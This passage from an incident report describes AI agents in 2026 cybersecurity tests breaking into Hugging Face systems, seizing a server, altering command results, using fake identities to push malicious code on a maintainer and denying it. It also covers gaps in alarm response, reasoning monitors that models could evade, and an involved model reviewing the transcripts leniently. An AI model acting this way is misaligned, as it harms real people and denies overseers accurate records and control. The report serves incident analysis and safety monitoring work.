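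The agents sometimes checked each other. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the others for consent. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person), and the first agent dropped the idea. Yet METR thinks the agent that objected probably took part in the attack. If so, it treated tricking a person as wrong but breaking into the company's servers as acceptable. Another agent announced a riskier plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none of them answered.

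### Alarms without a response

OpenAI had several warnings before it connected its agents to the break-in, which took place between 11 and 13 July:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Similar activity continued |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced it to the cybersecurity test but advised that the run need not stop |
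| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal software server | Staff found that agents had taken control of the server, rebuilt it and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The alarm that led to the discovery came eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems, and it concerned a different set of actions. Security tools of this kind share no training with the agents and read network and account activity instead of the agents' own words. They had raised an alarm two weeks before the break-in, but no response followed in June. According to OpenAI, incident response leaders still didn't know about the message board, or understand its significance, in early July.

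Hugging Face found the break-in independently. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted through security data for real signs of trouble, and links between several of them revealed the attack. The company had shut the agents out by 13 July. Like the agents, the monitor was a language model, but it read records from the systems under attack and had no access to the agents' explanations.

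OpenAI already had a monitor that read agents' reasoning, but used it mainly on internal coding, not on research tests like this one. It has since extended the monitor and changed what happens after an alarm. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. In June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, but OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

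OpenAI's estimate that this monitor would have given more than a day's warning may be right, given how plainly the agents wrote. But OpenAI revised the monitor after the incident, so it may work better on that failure than on the next one. The monitor also depends on agents writing informative reasoning, which newer models do less. OpenAI acknowledges that models like GPT-6 Astra could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, though the evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to try. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, said in an article by the news site Transformer that monitorability has "no good substitute now".

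Records of actions can also be unreliable, because an agent may be able to change them, so a monitor needs a record that the agent can't write to. METR found that agents had altered command results in at least 96 of its transcripts. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those monitors use different records from the ones METR received.

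### One of the attackers' models as investigator

METR's investigation was also an unplanned test of a model reviewing behavior that was partly its own. The transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do most of the analysis. This cost about $400,000, which OpenAI covered with free credits.

The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding title. Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy of Sol review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved it. The second copy had the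 same weights as the first and was even more lenient. It also seems to have taken its standard partly from the agents under review.

Sol also made ordinary errors. Its search for altered command results missed some, including one altered by the agent that had started the message board. Its search for agents that considered alerting humans returned ten cases, but only three to six were real. A copy of Sol also reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

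METR didn't catch Sol lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. The investigation also doesn't show that shared training caused the errors. METR has found AI agents unreliable at this sort of analysis before, and most of the transcripts came from the other model. Giving a sample of the same transcripts to another company's model would help test this. If that model described the malicious code plainly and Sol did not, it would be evidence that Sol's leniency was specific to its own training or to its developer's.

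The investigators had some protection against these errors because they traced messages back to the agents that wrote them, read selected passages themselves and questioned OpenAI's researchers. They say the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. If investigators don't use an imperfect AI reviewer for an incident of this size, most of the record may realistically go unread.

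### The UK AI Security Institute's own incident

Less than two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident in one of its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, a Mythos agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

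The activity began on 25 July, and the institute discovered it on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reading the agent's record within minutes and had ended every run within an hour. But the alarm could come up to three days after the act, because the institute had general security monitoring but did not monitor the agents as they worked. It has since started to introduce monitoring that can block an action during a test.

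By then, people outside the institute had prevented the worst outcome. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute's account doesn't mention any agent alerting anyone. Later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind. Even when a user of the code-sharing site GitHub publicly called the code malicious, the agent denied any wrongdoing, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

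The agent's reasoning contained an ambiguous warning. The agent considered whether its surroundings were real and decided that GitHub probably was, but it seems to have treated the developers there as part of the test. The institute describes the evidence about the agent's beliefs as mixed. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. An agent that checked its actions only against its written instructions might therefore have found no violation.

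In a separate incident, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software library, and wrote repeatedly that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found that the evidence available to the model clearly pointed to the real internet, and that the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but still attacked. A monitor that accepted the model's stated belief would have excused a real attack, so it is safer for a monitor to judge the action as if it were real before considering what the model believed.
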